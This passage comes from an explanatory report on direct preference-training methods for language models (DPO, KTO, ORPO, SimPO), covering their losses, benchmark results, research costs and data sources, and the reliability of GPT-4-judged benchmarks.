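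If the policy raises the probability of desirable answers in a crude way that also moves it far from the reference model, the reference point *z*₀ rises too and cancels the gain. Computing *z*₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which direct alignment methods avoid. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead match each prompt in a small batch with the answer to a different prompt, average the log-ratios, and replace a negative average with zero. They acknowledge that this estimate is biased.

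KTO treats the two answers in the example as separate items, with *r* equal to 2 for the desirable one and −6 for the undesirable one. With β at 0.1, both weights at 1 and the reference point *z*₀ at 0, the losses are 0.45 and 0.35. The desirable answer is above the reference point and the undesirable one is below it, as intended. If the policy had drifted further overall and *z*₀ were 4, the desirable answer would fall below the reference point and its loss would rise to 0.55.

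Because the curve is flat at both ends, KTO nearly ignores an answer whose *r* is very far from *z*₀ in either direction. DPO, by contrast, gives nearly full weight to pairs the model gets badly wrong. Ignoring such examples is wise if they are mislabelled, but it also means the model never learns difficult examples with correct labels. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a smaller β and more passes through the data. They recommend DPO when pairs are available and contain little noise or contradiction.

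It isn't clear how much of KTO is prospect theory. The default setting, λ_D = λ_U = 1, removes the loss aversion. For unbalanced data, the KTO paper recommends weights that make the desirable answers count for between 1 and 1.5 times as much in total as the undesirable ones, so any asymmetry favours gains. The paper also concedes that people almost certainly value text differently from monetary gambles. The S shape of the value function does seem to matter, though. Replacing it with a curve like DPO's lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53.5 to 42.5.

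Ethayarajh and colleagues started from the SFT version of Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and trained it for one pass over UltraFeedback with β at 0.1 and both weights at 1. On GSM8K, the SFT model scored 39.0, the DPO-trained model 40.0 and the KTO-trained model 53.5, which is the headline result. When they gave KTO only one of the two answers in each pair, halving the data, it still reached 50.0. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, KTO scored 52.6 and DPO 44.1. The two were within a point of each other on tests of general knowledge and programming. All of these tests have fixed answers or automatic checks, so the scores don't depend on a judge model's preferences.

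The KTO researchers also claim more broadly that KTO matches or exceeds DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. On models that had first been through SFT, KTO did about as well as DPO. It was clearly better when they skipped SFT, because DPO's answers then became much longer and rambling. In another test, they trained Mistral 7B on the OpenAssistant data with only one answer per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the KTO model's answers to the dataset's own 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO, but each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points. It is still impressive that KTO did not do visibly worse with so much less data.

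They recommend a learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for KTO, ten times their default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO on models of about 8 billion parameters. This difference matters for some of the comparisons by other groups.

### Preference training inside SFT

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, was motivated by a problem with SFT, the step before DPO. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, trained a 350-million-parameter model with SFT only on the chosen answers from Anthropic's preference data, and found that the probability of the rejected answers rose too. The SFT loss raises the probability of the example text but has no term that penalizes text to avoid, and rejected answers share most of their vocabulary and style with chosen ones. SFT therefore teaches the model to produce both good and bad conversational answers, which preference training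 must later separate.

Hong and colleagues proposed to do both at once by adding a mild penalty to SFT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\text{odds}(y_w\mid x)}{\text{odds}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

$$\text{odds}(y\mid x)=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{1-P(y\mid x)},\qquad P(y\mid x)=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right)$$

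L_SFT is the ordinary next-token loss on the chosen answer, |*y*| is the length of an answer in tokens, λ is the weight of the penalty, and *P* is the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. The method uses no reference model, so it doesn't keep a second model in memory, and each batch takes half as many forward passes as in DPO. It also needs no separate SFT stage, since the loss includes the SFT term.

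In the example, the chosen answer averages −58/40 = −1.45 per token and the rejected one −61/50 = −1.22. These correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.235 and 0.295, and to odds of 0.31 and 0.42. Because the rejected answer has the higher odds, the odds-ratio term is 0.86, compared with 0.69 for a tie. With λ at 0.1, the whole loss is 1.45 + 0.1 × 0.86, or about 1.54, and the SFT term accounts for 94% of it.

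Using odds makes the contrast gentler than using a plain ratio of probabilities. The log-odds of the two answers differ by 0.31 and their average log-probabilities by only 0.23, so the model has to change less to widen the gap in log-odds by a given amount than to widen the gap in log-probabilities by the same amount. Hong and colleagues found that the plain ratio reduced the probability of rejected answers too much for a model still learning the basics of conversation.

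The ORPO experiments set λ to 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama 2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters). On Mistral with λ at 0.1, the chosen answers became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones less. At 1.0, both became less probable, which is likelihood displacement again. An SFT term evidently guards against displacement only if its relative weight is large enough. The model trained with λ at 1.0 was also worse than the one trained at 0.1 at mathematics, reasoning and extracting information, but better at open-ended tasks such as role-play.

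The best model, Mistral-ORPO-β, was Mistral 7B trained on a cleaned version of UltraFeedback. It scored 12.20% on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and 7.32 out of 10 on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to 80 questions. Zephyr-β, which has the same base model but went through SFT and then DPO, scored 10.99% on AlpacaEval 2. ORPO scored 11.33% when trained on the uncleaned data. The reported uncertainty for each AlpacaEval 2 score is about one point, so ORPO's single stage seems to have done about as well as SFT followed by DPO.

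Hong and colleagues also trained models with DPO. Phi-2 scored 6.35% on AlpacaEval 2 with ORPO but only 0.78% with SFT and DPO, and the DPO version of Llama 2 7B produced text that they could not evaluate. They took this as support for ORPO. But they ran DPO at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the default that Ethayarajh and colleagues give, which might well explain the poor results. In a third set of tests, they compared the methods on small OPT models, using a reward model they had trained as the judge. ORPO lost to DPO at 125 million parameters, narrowly or clearly depending on the dataset, and won at 1.3 billion, with win rates of 57.8% and 70.9%.

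### Averaging over tokens

DPO's implicit reward and the policy's own probabilities can rank the same two answers differently. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, measured the mismatch in a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In almost half of the pairs that the implicit reward ordered correctly, the chosen answer had the lower average log-probability per token. SimPO, or simple preference optimization, makes this average the reward and drops the reference model:

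$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,a(y_w)-\beta\,a(y_l)-\gamma\big)\Big],\qquad a(y)=\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{|y|}$$

Here *a*(*y*) is an answer's average log-probability per token, β scales the averages, and γ is a margin by which the chosen answer's reward should exceed the rejected one's. Meng and colleagues found that β between 2.0 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5 generally worked well. Such a β would be enormous in DPO, but SimPO applies it to per-token averages, which typically differ by fractions of a point.

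Under SimPO, the example pair is in the wrong order, because the preferred response's average of −1.45 is lower than the rejected response's −1.22. With β at 2 and γ at 1, the rewards are −2.90 and −2.44, the expression inside the sigmoid is −1.46 and the loss is 1.67. The policy has improved on the reference model, whose averages were −1.50 and −1.10, by narrowing the gap from 0.40 to 0.23. This improvement doesn't affect SimPO's loss, which is calculated without the reference model.

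The disagreement with DPO is partly about length. Every extra token lowers the total log-probability, so the chosen answer's lead of −58 over −61 depends on its being ten tokens shorter. At its own average of −1.45 per token, a 50-token answer would total −72.5. Dividing by the number of tokens (length normalization) removes this advantage. DPO doesn't divide by length, but its reference model partly corrects for it, because a long answer has a low total under both models and the ratio cancels much of the effect. A method without a reference model needs another way to correct for length.

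Experiments support this. When Meng and colleagues removed the normalization from SimPO and retrained Mistral 7B, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, below the 15.1% for DPO, and it produced long, repetitive text. If the reward is the total log-probability, training has to inflate the probability of long answers whenever the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one. The rank correlation between an answer's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without normalization, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for SimPO. Setting γ to zero lowered the score less, to 16.8%.

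The SimPO paper's theoretical reason for averaging is weaker, so the case for length normalization rests mainly on its results. The paper describes the average log-probability as approximately the measure that guides generation. This is reasonable for beam search, a decoding method that keeps several candidate texts and often ranks them by that average. But when a model samples one token at a time, the chance of a particular answer depends on its total log-probability. Averaging also introduces a bias, because padding an answer with highly predictable tokens raises its average.

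The margin γ resembles IPO's target, but the SimPO loss keeps falling more slowly once a pair passes γ, whereas the IPO loss rises again beyond its target. As γ increased, the reward ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but the win rate rose at first and then fell. SimPO also has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and diverse data to keep the policy near its starting point, and measured fairly small drift in practice. They warn that without an explicit constraint, a model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

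The SimPO researchers reported gains over DPO in all four of their main setups, which used Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. In two setups, they ran SFT on a base model with UltraChat, a public dataset of conversations, and then trained it on UltraFeedback. In the other two, they started with the chat models released by Mistral and Meta, generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and used a small ranking model to pick the best and worst. The scores are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which adjust for the judge's bias toward long answers, and plain win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical prompts.

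| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, DPO | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 10.4 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B, chat | 26.8 | 32.1 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 15.9 | 23.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, chat | 40.3 | 44.7 | 32.6 | 33.8 |

The headline numbers, 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard, were the largest differences. The two methods scored nearly the same on MT-Bench. A later SimPO model based on Google's Gemma 2 9B reached 72.4% on AlpacaEval 2, up from 51.1% for the model it started from. But Meng and colleagues had labelled its training data with a stronger reward model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the new loss alone.

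SimPO also ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory. Meng and colleagues note that DPO would use as little memory if implementations ran the reference model separately from the preference training, though few did.

### The choices that separate the methods

The methods differ mainly in four design choices. The last column of the table shows how another training step would affect the example pair at the settings above.

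| Method | Reference model | Labels | Length normalization | Stages, counting SFT | Next step on the example pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | Paired | No | Two | Widens the gap |
| IPO | Yes | Paired | No | Two | Narrows the gap |
| KTO | Yes | Single | No | Usually two | Raises one answer and lowers the other, separately |
| ORPO | No | Paired | Yes | One | Mostly raises the chosen answer |
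| SimPO | No | Paired | Yes | Two | Widens the gap |

Some of these entries have exceptions. KTO can run without a reference model, for example. Ethayarajh and colleagues' reference-free version scored 47.5 on GSM8K, worse than standard KTO but better than their DPO model. They also found that Llama models of 13 and 30 billion parameters did about as well with KTO alone as with SFT first, which would make KTO a one-stage method for strong enough base models. ORPO, by contrast, did better with a separate SFT stage. Meng and colleagues started it from the same SFT models as the other methods to keep their comparison fair, and found that this gave better results than starting from the base model. But the extra stage gives up the convenience of one-stage training, which was ORPO's main selling point.

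ORPO and SimPO, the two methods without a reference model, are also the two with length normalization. SimPO fails without length normalization, which suggests that the two choices are linked. The type of label is a more independent choice. KTO can use data that the other methods can't, such as a log of approved and disapproved answers to thousands of different prompts, and this is an advantage whether or not it beats DPO on paired data.

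Most of these ingredients were available in 2023. Meng and colleagues list two methods from that year, RRHF and SLiC-HF, whose losses have no reference model. RRHF already used length-normalized log-probabilities, SLiC-HF already had a margin, and both added an SFT term. The same list includes CPO, which removes the reference model from the DPO loss and adds an SFT term, and R-DPO, which keeps the whole DPO loss and adds a correction for length. A researcher with a working DPO program could try many such combinations by changing a few lines, which helps explain why so many appeared so quickly.

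All of these methods change the loss but don't specify which pairs to train on. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) instead keeps the standard DPO loss and changes only how the pairs are built, so that any difference in the results comes from the data. The data and the starting model may matter a lot, judging by Meng and colleagues' results. Their DPO version of Llama 3 8B scored 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2 in the base setup and 40.3% in the chat setup, a difference several times larger than any they found between DPO and SimPO.

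## What the research cost and who paid for its inputs

A single DPO training run costs very little. With the Stanford group's released code, training Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on Anthropic's public preference data takes about an hour and a half of SFT and two hours and 45 minutes of DPO. The job runs on four Nvidia A100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so it uses about 17 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary by provider and date, but at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the job costs about $34.

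### From one run to a whole paper

Most of the later work used models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which cost somewhat more to train. *ZEPHYR* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known early model trained with DPO. Its experiments typically took two to four hours on 16 A100s, which is 32 to 64 GPU-hours, or $64 to $128 at the same price. Meng and colleagues ran all of their SimPO training on eight H100s, a newer and faster processor. The largest models in the KTO experiments had 30 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the policy and the reference model together take up 120 gigabytes before any training overhead, which is more than one 80-gigabyte processor can hold but well within the capacity of a machine with eight.

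A paper needs many more runs than the one behind its headline result, and researchers rarely publish a full count. Rafailov and colleagues give one for their sentiment experiment, where they trained 22 models to compare DPO with its rivals at different settings. The KTO experiments covered seven models and at least six training methods, or around 40 trained models, not counting runs to tune settings. Some runs fail and have to be redone. Tunstall and colleagues first ran SFT on 1.47 million conversations. The resulting model used odd capitalization and prefaced answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car, so they cut the data to about 200,000 conversations and started again.

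Comparing methods fairly multiplies the cost. Meng and colleagues tested nine methods, searching over four learning rates for each as well as method-specific settings, such as three values of β for DPO and 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. Trying every combination would take 244 runs for each starting model, or 976 for all four. If each run lasted an hour on eight processors, the total would be about 7,800 GPU-hours, or $15,600 at $2 per hour, though H100s usually cost more than A100s. They may well have spent less, for instance by varying one setting at a time, but the estimate shows that a method that costs about a hundred dollars to train can cost thousands to evaluate properly. Meng and colleagues suspect that earlier papers tuned their baselines too little.

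Labour probably cost more than the processors. Three months of a doctoral student's pay at an American university would cover well over a hundred runs at $34 each. DPO also saved labour, because it has fewer parts than PPO that can break. The Stanford code's developers estimate that adding a new dataset takes no more than about ten minutes.

Even including the sweeps and salaries, these are ordinary sums for a research grant. Counting only the cost of the runs, the work was cheap.

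### The models underneath

All of these runs started from models that others had pretrained. Pythia came from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, Llama from Meta, and Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral AI. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. EleutherAI trained Pythia 2.8B on about 300 billion tokens, which would have taken about 5 × 10²¹ operations. On A100s running at 40% of their peak speed, that is around 11,000 GPU-hours, about 650 times as many as SFT and DPO took together.

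Pythia was cheap to make compared with Llama 3 8B, which Meng and colleagues used a year later. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, that took about 140 times as much computation as Pythia 2.8B and would cost around $3 million at $2 per A100-hour. These are rough estimates that leave out salaries, data preparation and failed attempts, but it seems that trying out a new loss stayed cheap while the base models became far more expensive to make.

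Stronger base models also made the methods easier to tell apart. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Pythia and first-generation Llama models on public data, most of it human conversations and votes. They found that preference training added virtually nothing to SFT in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also found no significant difference between KTO and DPO on any of the Pythia models, and suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before such differences appear. Researchers restricted to Pythia could have afforded the same experiments but might have learned much less from them.

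The original DPO paper used other people's work at nearly every step. For the sentiment task, Rafailov and colleagues took GPT-2 large from OpenAI and labelled their preference pairs with an existing sentiment classifier. For summaries, they used a version of EleutherAI's GPT-J that the open-source group CarperAI had already trained with SFT. The human comparisons of summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 study. For dialogue, they used Anthropic's collection of 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers and a label for the preferred one. They used GPT-4 for most of the judging and volunteers for the rest.

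### Where the preference pairs came from

Anthropic's collection was the standard public source of human preferences when DPO appeared. The company had paid for the labels and then released them for free. Another widely used source, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, whose creators included Ethayarajh, infers preferences from the votes of Reddit users, who did not know they were labelling training data. OpenAssistant, also widely used, relied on volunteers. For SFT, many open models used ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Lambert describes such data as a legal grey area, since most of these datasets had no licence or had been gathered without consent.

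In 2023, a group led from Tsinghua University in Beijing released UltraFeedback, a dataset that used GPT-4 instead of human labelers. The group collected about 64,000 prompts and gave each one to four language models from a pool of commercial and open systems. GPT-4 then rated each answer on criteria such as following instructions, honesty and helpfulness. The dataset holds around 256,000 rated answers, which anyone can turn into preference pairs.

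Tunstall and colleagues built each preference pair by taking the answer with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picking the rejected one at random from the other three. They didn't simply use the lowest-rated answer because they wanted more variety and harder comparisons. Many later papers reused these pairs, so a choice made for one model became part of how researchers tested DPO and its rivals.

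If each GPT-4 rating cost one cent, which is a guess for illustration, the labels would have cost about $2,560, or 20 to 40 times as much as one of Tunstall and colleagues' experiments. Hiring people to read a quarter of a million answers would still have cost far more, and every later user got the ratings for free. The ratings were worth having because they came from GPT-4, which OpenAI had spent far more to develop.

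The synthetic labels also seem to have worked better than the human ones. In May 2024, Lambert presented preliminary results for a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. DPO on Anthropic's human data slightly improved the model's chat, safety and truthfulness scores, and DPO on UltraFeedback produced larger gains. These results show why academics came to depend on GPT-4's labels, but not that GPT-4 is a better labeler than a careful person, because Anthropic's data has a reputation for being noisy.

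### How Zephyr put the pieces together

Zephyr made DPO popular. According to Lambert, it was the first DPO model to attract wide attention, more than four months after the method appeared. A team at Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, built it from Mistral 7B without using human labels.

The recipe's first stage, SFT, used the 200,000 remaining conversations from UltraChat, a dataset generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The second stage, DPO, used the UltraFeedback pairs with β at 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Lambert recalls that such a low rate seemed weird at the time and later became standard. The final model was trained for one pass over the SFT data and three over the preference pairs.

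Tunstall and colleagues also trained versions of Mistral 7B with parts of the recipe missing. The AlpacaEval results in the table are from the first version of the test, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training applied to Mistral 7B | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
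| SFT, then more SFT on the best UltraFeedback answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
| Final Zephyr: SFT, then three passes of DPO | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Without SFT, the model never learned the conversation format and kept printing the markers that separate speakers. More SFT on the best answers made the scores worse, which suggests that the model learned something from the contrast between good and bad answers that it could not learn from the good answers alone.

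The main comparison was with Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times the size that Meta had trained with a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr scored higher on MT-Bench, 7.34 against 6.86, and slightly lower on AlpacaEval, 90.6% against 92.7%. This was a striking result for a few hours of training, but a limited one. Zephyr was much worse than the commercial models at mathematics and programming, and it scored 61.4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 69.8 for Llama 2 Chat 70B. Its developers did not try to make it safe. GPT-4 both rated the training data and graded the results, and Tunstall and colleagues warn that it is known to favour models trained on its own output.

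The table also shows that Zephyr got most of its quality before DPO, from a strong free base model and conversations written by GPT-3.5. After SFT alone, Mistral 7B scored 6.64 on MT-Bench, only about 0.2 below Llama 2 Chat 70B. Tunstall and colleagues write that adding DPO gave a large increase on both benchmarks. The first pass raised the AlpacaEval score by only 0.4 points, less than the reported uncertainty of 1.2, but the full three passes made a clear difference.

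Zephyr's training results bear on the argument behind IPO, that DPO overfits. After one pass of DPO, Zephyr ordered almost all of its training pairs correctly, a sign of severe overfitting, yet the two extra passes still improved its scores. But when SFT had run for more than one pass, longer DPO training made the model worse.

University groups working on three later methods used data, a starting model or software from the Hugging Face team behind Zephyr. Hong and colleagues trained ORPO on Zephyr's version of UltraFeedback. They trained their DPO and PPO models with TRL, a free software library for post-training, and six of the seven people credited with TRL also worked on Zephyr. Ethayarajh and colleagues started from Zephyr's SFT model when they compared KTO with DPO on mathematics, reasoning and programming tests. Meng and colleagues followed Zephyr's whole pipeline for half of their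 experiments and used Hugging Face's published training code for all of them.

### How academic the wave was

Three of the five methods came from universities, or very nearly so, and their inputs came largely from companies.

| Method | Where the researchers worked | Main starting models | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Stanford; one author also at CZ Biohub | GPT-2 large, GPT-J, Pythia | Anthropic and OpenAI comparisons, classifier labels |
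| IPO | Google DeepMind | None | Three or four invented answers |
| KTO | Stanford and Contextual AI | Pythia, Llama, Mistral 7B | Anthropic, Stanford Human Preferences, OpenAssistant, UltraFeedback |
| ORPO | KAIST, South Korea | OPT, Phi-2, Llama 2, Mistral 7B | Anthropic, UltraFeedback |
| SimPO | University of Virginia and Princeton | Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B | UltraFeedback, partly with new answers |

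CZ Biohub is a non-profit research institute. Meta made the OPT family of models, Microsoft made Phi-2 and Google made Gemma. Pythia and GPT-J are the only starting models in the table that did not come from a company.

Three of the five KTO authors listed the start-up Contextual AI as an affiliation, one of them jointly with Stanford, and the first author, Ethayarajh, had been an intern at the company. KTO is therefore at least as much a company project as a university one. The IPO paper came from Google DeepMind, which could have paid for far larger experiments than any university, but the paper was mostly theory and trained no language model.

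The university groups had modest, conventional funding. Rafailov and colleagues thank two Stanford programmes and the US Office of Naval Research for grants, and a Stanford research centre for some of their computing. The US National Science Foundation and a Sloan fellowship helped fund the SimPO work, and one of its two lead authors held an Apple fellowship. University and company researchers also shared advice. Tunstall and colleagues thank three of the DPO authors for sharing what they had learned, and Meng and colleagues thank Tunstall.

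Zephyr's developers write that it would have been impossible without Hugging Face's own computing cluster. Lambert's team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, did all of the training for a study comparing DPO with PPO on Google's TPU processors, through a programme that lends them to researchers. Even on one of the larger machines, a 70-billion-parameter policy and a second model of the same size barely fitted.

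### What "low-budget" can mean here

A university group could test a new loss on a low budget in 2023 or 2024. A run cost tens or hundreds of dollars, and a thorough comparison perhaps tens of thousands. But the results also depended on models and labels that others had paid for and released for free. Without these releases, a group would have had to pretrain its own model and pay for its own labels before its first experiment, and pretraining alone could cost far more than all of its DPO runs.

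Meta made Llama 3 for its own reasons and would have spent the same amount if nobody in Virginia or Princeton had downloaded it, so adding the model's whole cost to SimPO's budget would be just as misleading. The university groups needed several companies to give away things they had made for other purposes, and had no control over whether the companies did so. Meta and Mistral published the weights of their chat models but not the full details of their training, so Meng and colleagues could not tell whether these starting models had already been through RLHF.

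Relying on free inputs also limited which questions academics could study. Losses were a good subject because a new loss can be tested on existing preference pairs. Collecting fresh human judgments of a model's own answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, requires paying people again each time the model changes. Lambert was referring to this gap in 2024 when he said that the field had become easier to enter but that academics still lacked industry's resources. GPT-4's ratings filled part of the gap cheaply, but using them trained models towards GPT-4's preferences instead of people's.

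## How results were checked, and what the checks missed

The second premise of the argument is that results in this field were cheap to check. Checks differ in price, running time, noise and validity. Noise is how much a check's result would change by chance if someone repeated it with other prompts, and validity is whether it measures what researchers want to know. A check can do well on the first three and still lack validity, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too low. The benchmarks behind most DPO papers did very well on price and speed, less well on noise, and worst on validity.

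### Three benchmarks with a model as judge

Papers on DPO and its variants mostly reported scores on MT-Bench, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In all three, a version of GPT-4 judges the answers. Such benchmarks are usually compared against Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site had gathered over a million votes by 2024, but collecting votes is too slow and expensive for testing every experimental model.

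The group behind Chatbot Arena also made MT-Bench, which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. MT-Bench has 80 handwritten two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and role-play. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which each sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer out of 10 without seeing a rival answer, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

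AlpacaEval 2 has 805 single-turn instructions. The model under test and a baseline, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. A GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the two answers in random order and picks one. The software records the probability that the judge gave to its choice, so a narrow preference for the tested model might count as 0.55 of a win. The win rate is the average of these scores over all the instructions.

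Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They sorted the prompts into 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo score each prompt on seven qualities, such as how specific it was and how much expertise it required. The final benchmark has 500 prompts, two from each of 250 high-scoring topics. GPT-4 Turbo also serves as the judge. It first writes its own solution, then compares the tested model's answer with one from an early version of GPT-4 on a five-point scale, and repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order. A Bradley–Terry model turns the 1,000 judgments into a win rate.

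Li and colleagues compared all three benchmarks on the same 20 leading models. The last row of the table gives the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap.

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 80, with two turns each | 805 | 500 |
| Baseline | None | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4, March 2023 version |
| Score | Average grade out of 10 | Win rate | Win rate |
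| Judging cost per model | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Pairs of models clearly separated | 23% | 83% | 87% |

According to its documentation, AlpacaEval takes less than three minutes to run. MT-Bench needs fewer calls to the judge, and Arena-Hard needs slightly more, with longer replies. Both probably take minutes as well, depending on how many requests the provider accepts at once.

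People are much slower and more expensive. For an earlier version of the benchmark, AlpacaEval's developers paid crowd-workers $21 an hour, and 1,000 comparisons took about ten hours and cost $300. Their GPT-4 judge took 24 minutes and cost $13.60. At $300 per 1,000 comparisons, one pass through the 805 instructions would cost about $240. Checking all 244 runs in the full SimPO sweep estimated earlier for one starting model would cost about $59,000 with people and at most $2,440 with AlpacaEval 2. The second premise is clearly true for price and speed.

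### How often the judge agrees with people

The DPO paper tested its own judge, GPT-4. Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers and GPT-4 to compare summaries of Reddit posts from several models with summaries from their best PPO model. They gave GPT-4 two prompts. The simple one asked which summary better covered the important points, and the other also asked which was more concise. They collected 272 human responses for the main comparison, between DPO and PPO.

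| Judge | DPO's win rate against PPO | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 58% | 65% |
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 70% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 67% |

GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, so Rafailov and colleagues reasonably concluded that it could stand in for human judges. But the choice of prompt decided which method came out ahead. They found that GPT-4 favoured longer, more repetitive summaries than people did when given the simple prompt. They sensibly used the concise prompt for their main summarization results because its win rates were generally closer to the human ones, though this choice also helped DPO.

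GPT-4 agreed with people more often under the simple prompt than under the concise one, but its win rate was less accurate. This is possible because agreement counts every disagreement equally, while a win rate shifts only if more disagreements go one way than the other. If the percentages all describe the same comparisons, GPT-4 favoured PPO in about 68% of its disagreements with people under the simple prompt and 56% under the concise one. With more comparisons, evenly split disagreements would cancel out, but the lean towards PPO would remain.

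Zheng and colleagues ran a larger test with 58 raters, most of them graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 85% of the time on first answers, and the raters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. When raters disagreed with GPT-4 and then read its explanation, they called its judgment reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%.

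These figures overstate the judge's reliability for comparing DPO with its variants. The six models in the test ranged from the original LLaMA 13B, which had no chat training, to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy. Agreement was nearly 100% for the most unequal pairs of models but only about 70% for the closest ones. Models trained with DPO and its variants are likely to be close in quality when they share a base model and dataset and differ only in their loss.

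Agreement of 70% is also not much higher than a judge can get by always picking the longer answer. AlpacaEval's developers collected four human judgments on each of about 650 pairs of answers and measured how well different judges predicted the majority. Their GPT-4 judge was right 69.2% of the time, a single crowd-worker 65.7%, and the longer-answer rule 62.2%.

The correlations with Chatbot Arena are higher, but they barely measure whether a benchmark ranks similar models correctly. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) report a rank correlation of 0.98 across 38 models of very different quality. If a benchmark swapped first place with second, third with fourth and so on down a list of 38, its correlation with the true ranking would still be 0.996. On Li and colleagues' 20 leading models, which were closer in quality, the correlation for the same benchmark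 was 0.92.

### Sampling error

Even a perfect judge would give a noisy result, because 805 instructions are only a sample of what people might ask. For a win rate *p* measured on *n* prompts, the standard error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{805}}\approx 0.018$$

At a win rate near 50%, then, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 3.5 points either way. When two models are compared, both scores contain error. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or about 2.5 points near 50%. If two such models were equally good, a gap of more than about 5 points would appear by chance about 5% of the time.

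The table applies this formula to some of the gaps reported in earlier sections.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO over DPO, Mistral 7B base, AlpacaEval 2 | 6.4 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| SimPO over DPO, Mistral 7B chat, AlpacaEval 2 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| SimPO over DPO, Llama 3 8B base, AlpacaEval 2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| SimPO over DPO, Llama 3 8B chat, AlpacaEval 2 | 4.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
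| SimPO over DPO, Llama 3 8B chat, Arena-Hard | 1.2 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| ORPO over Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

These estimates are rough because they treat every comparison as a plain win or loss and the two models' errors as unrelated. Both assumptions probably overstate the noise, since AlpacaEval 2 scores close calls as fractions of a win and a prompt that suits one model will often suit the other. A test on the prompt-by-prompt results would be more precise.

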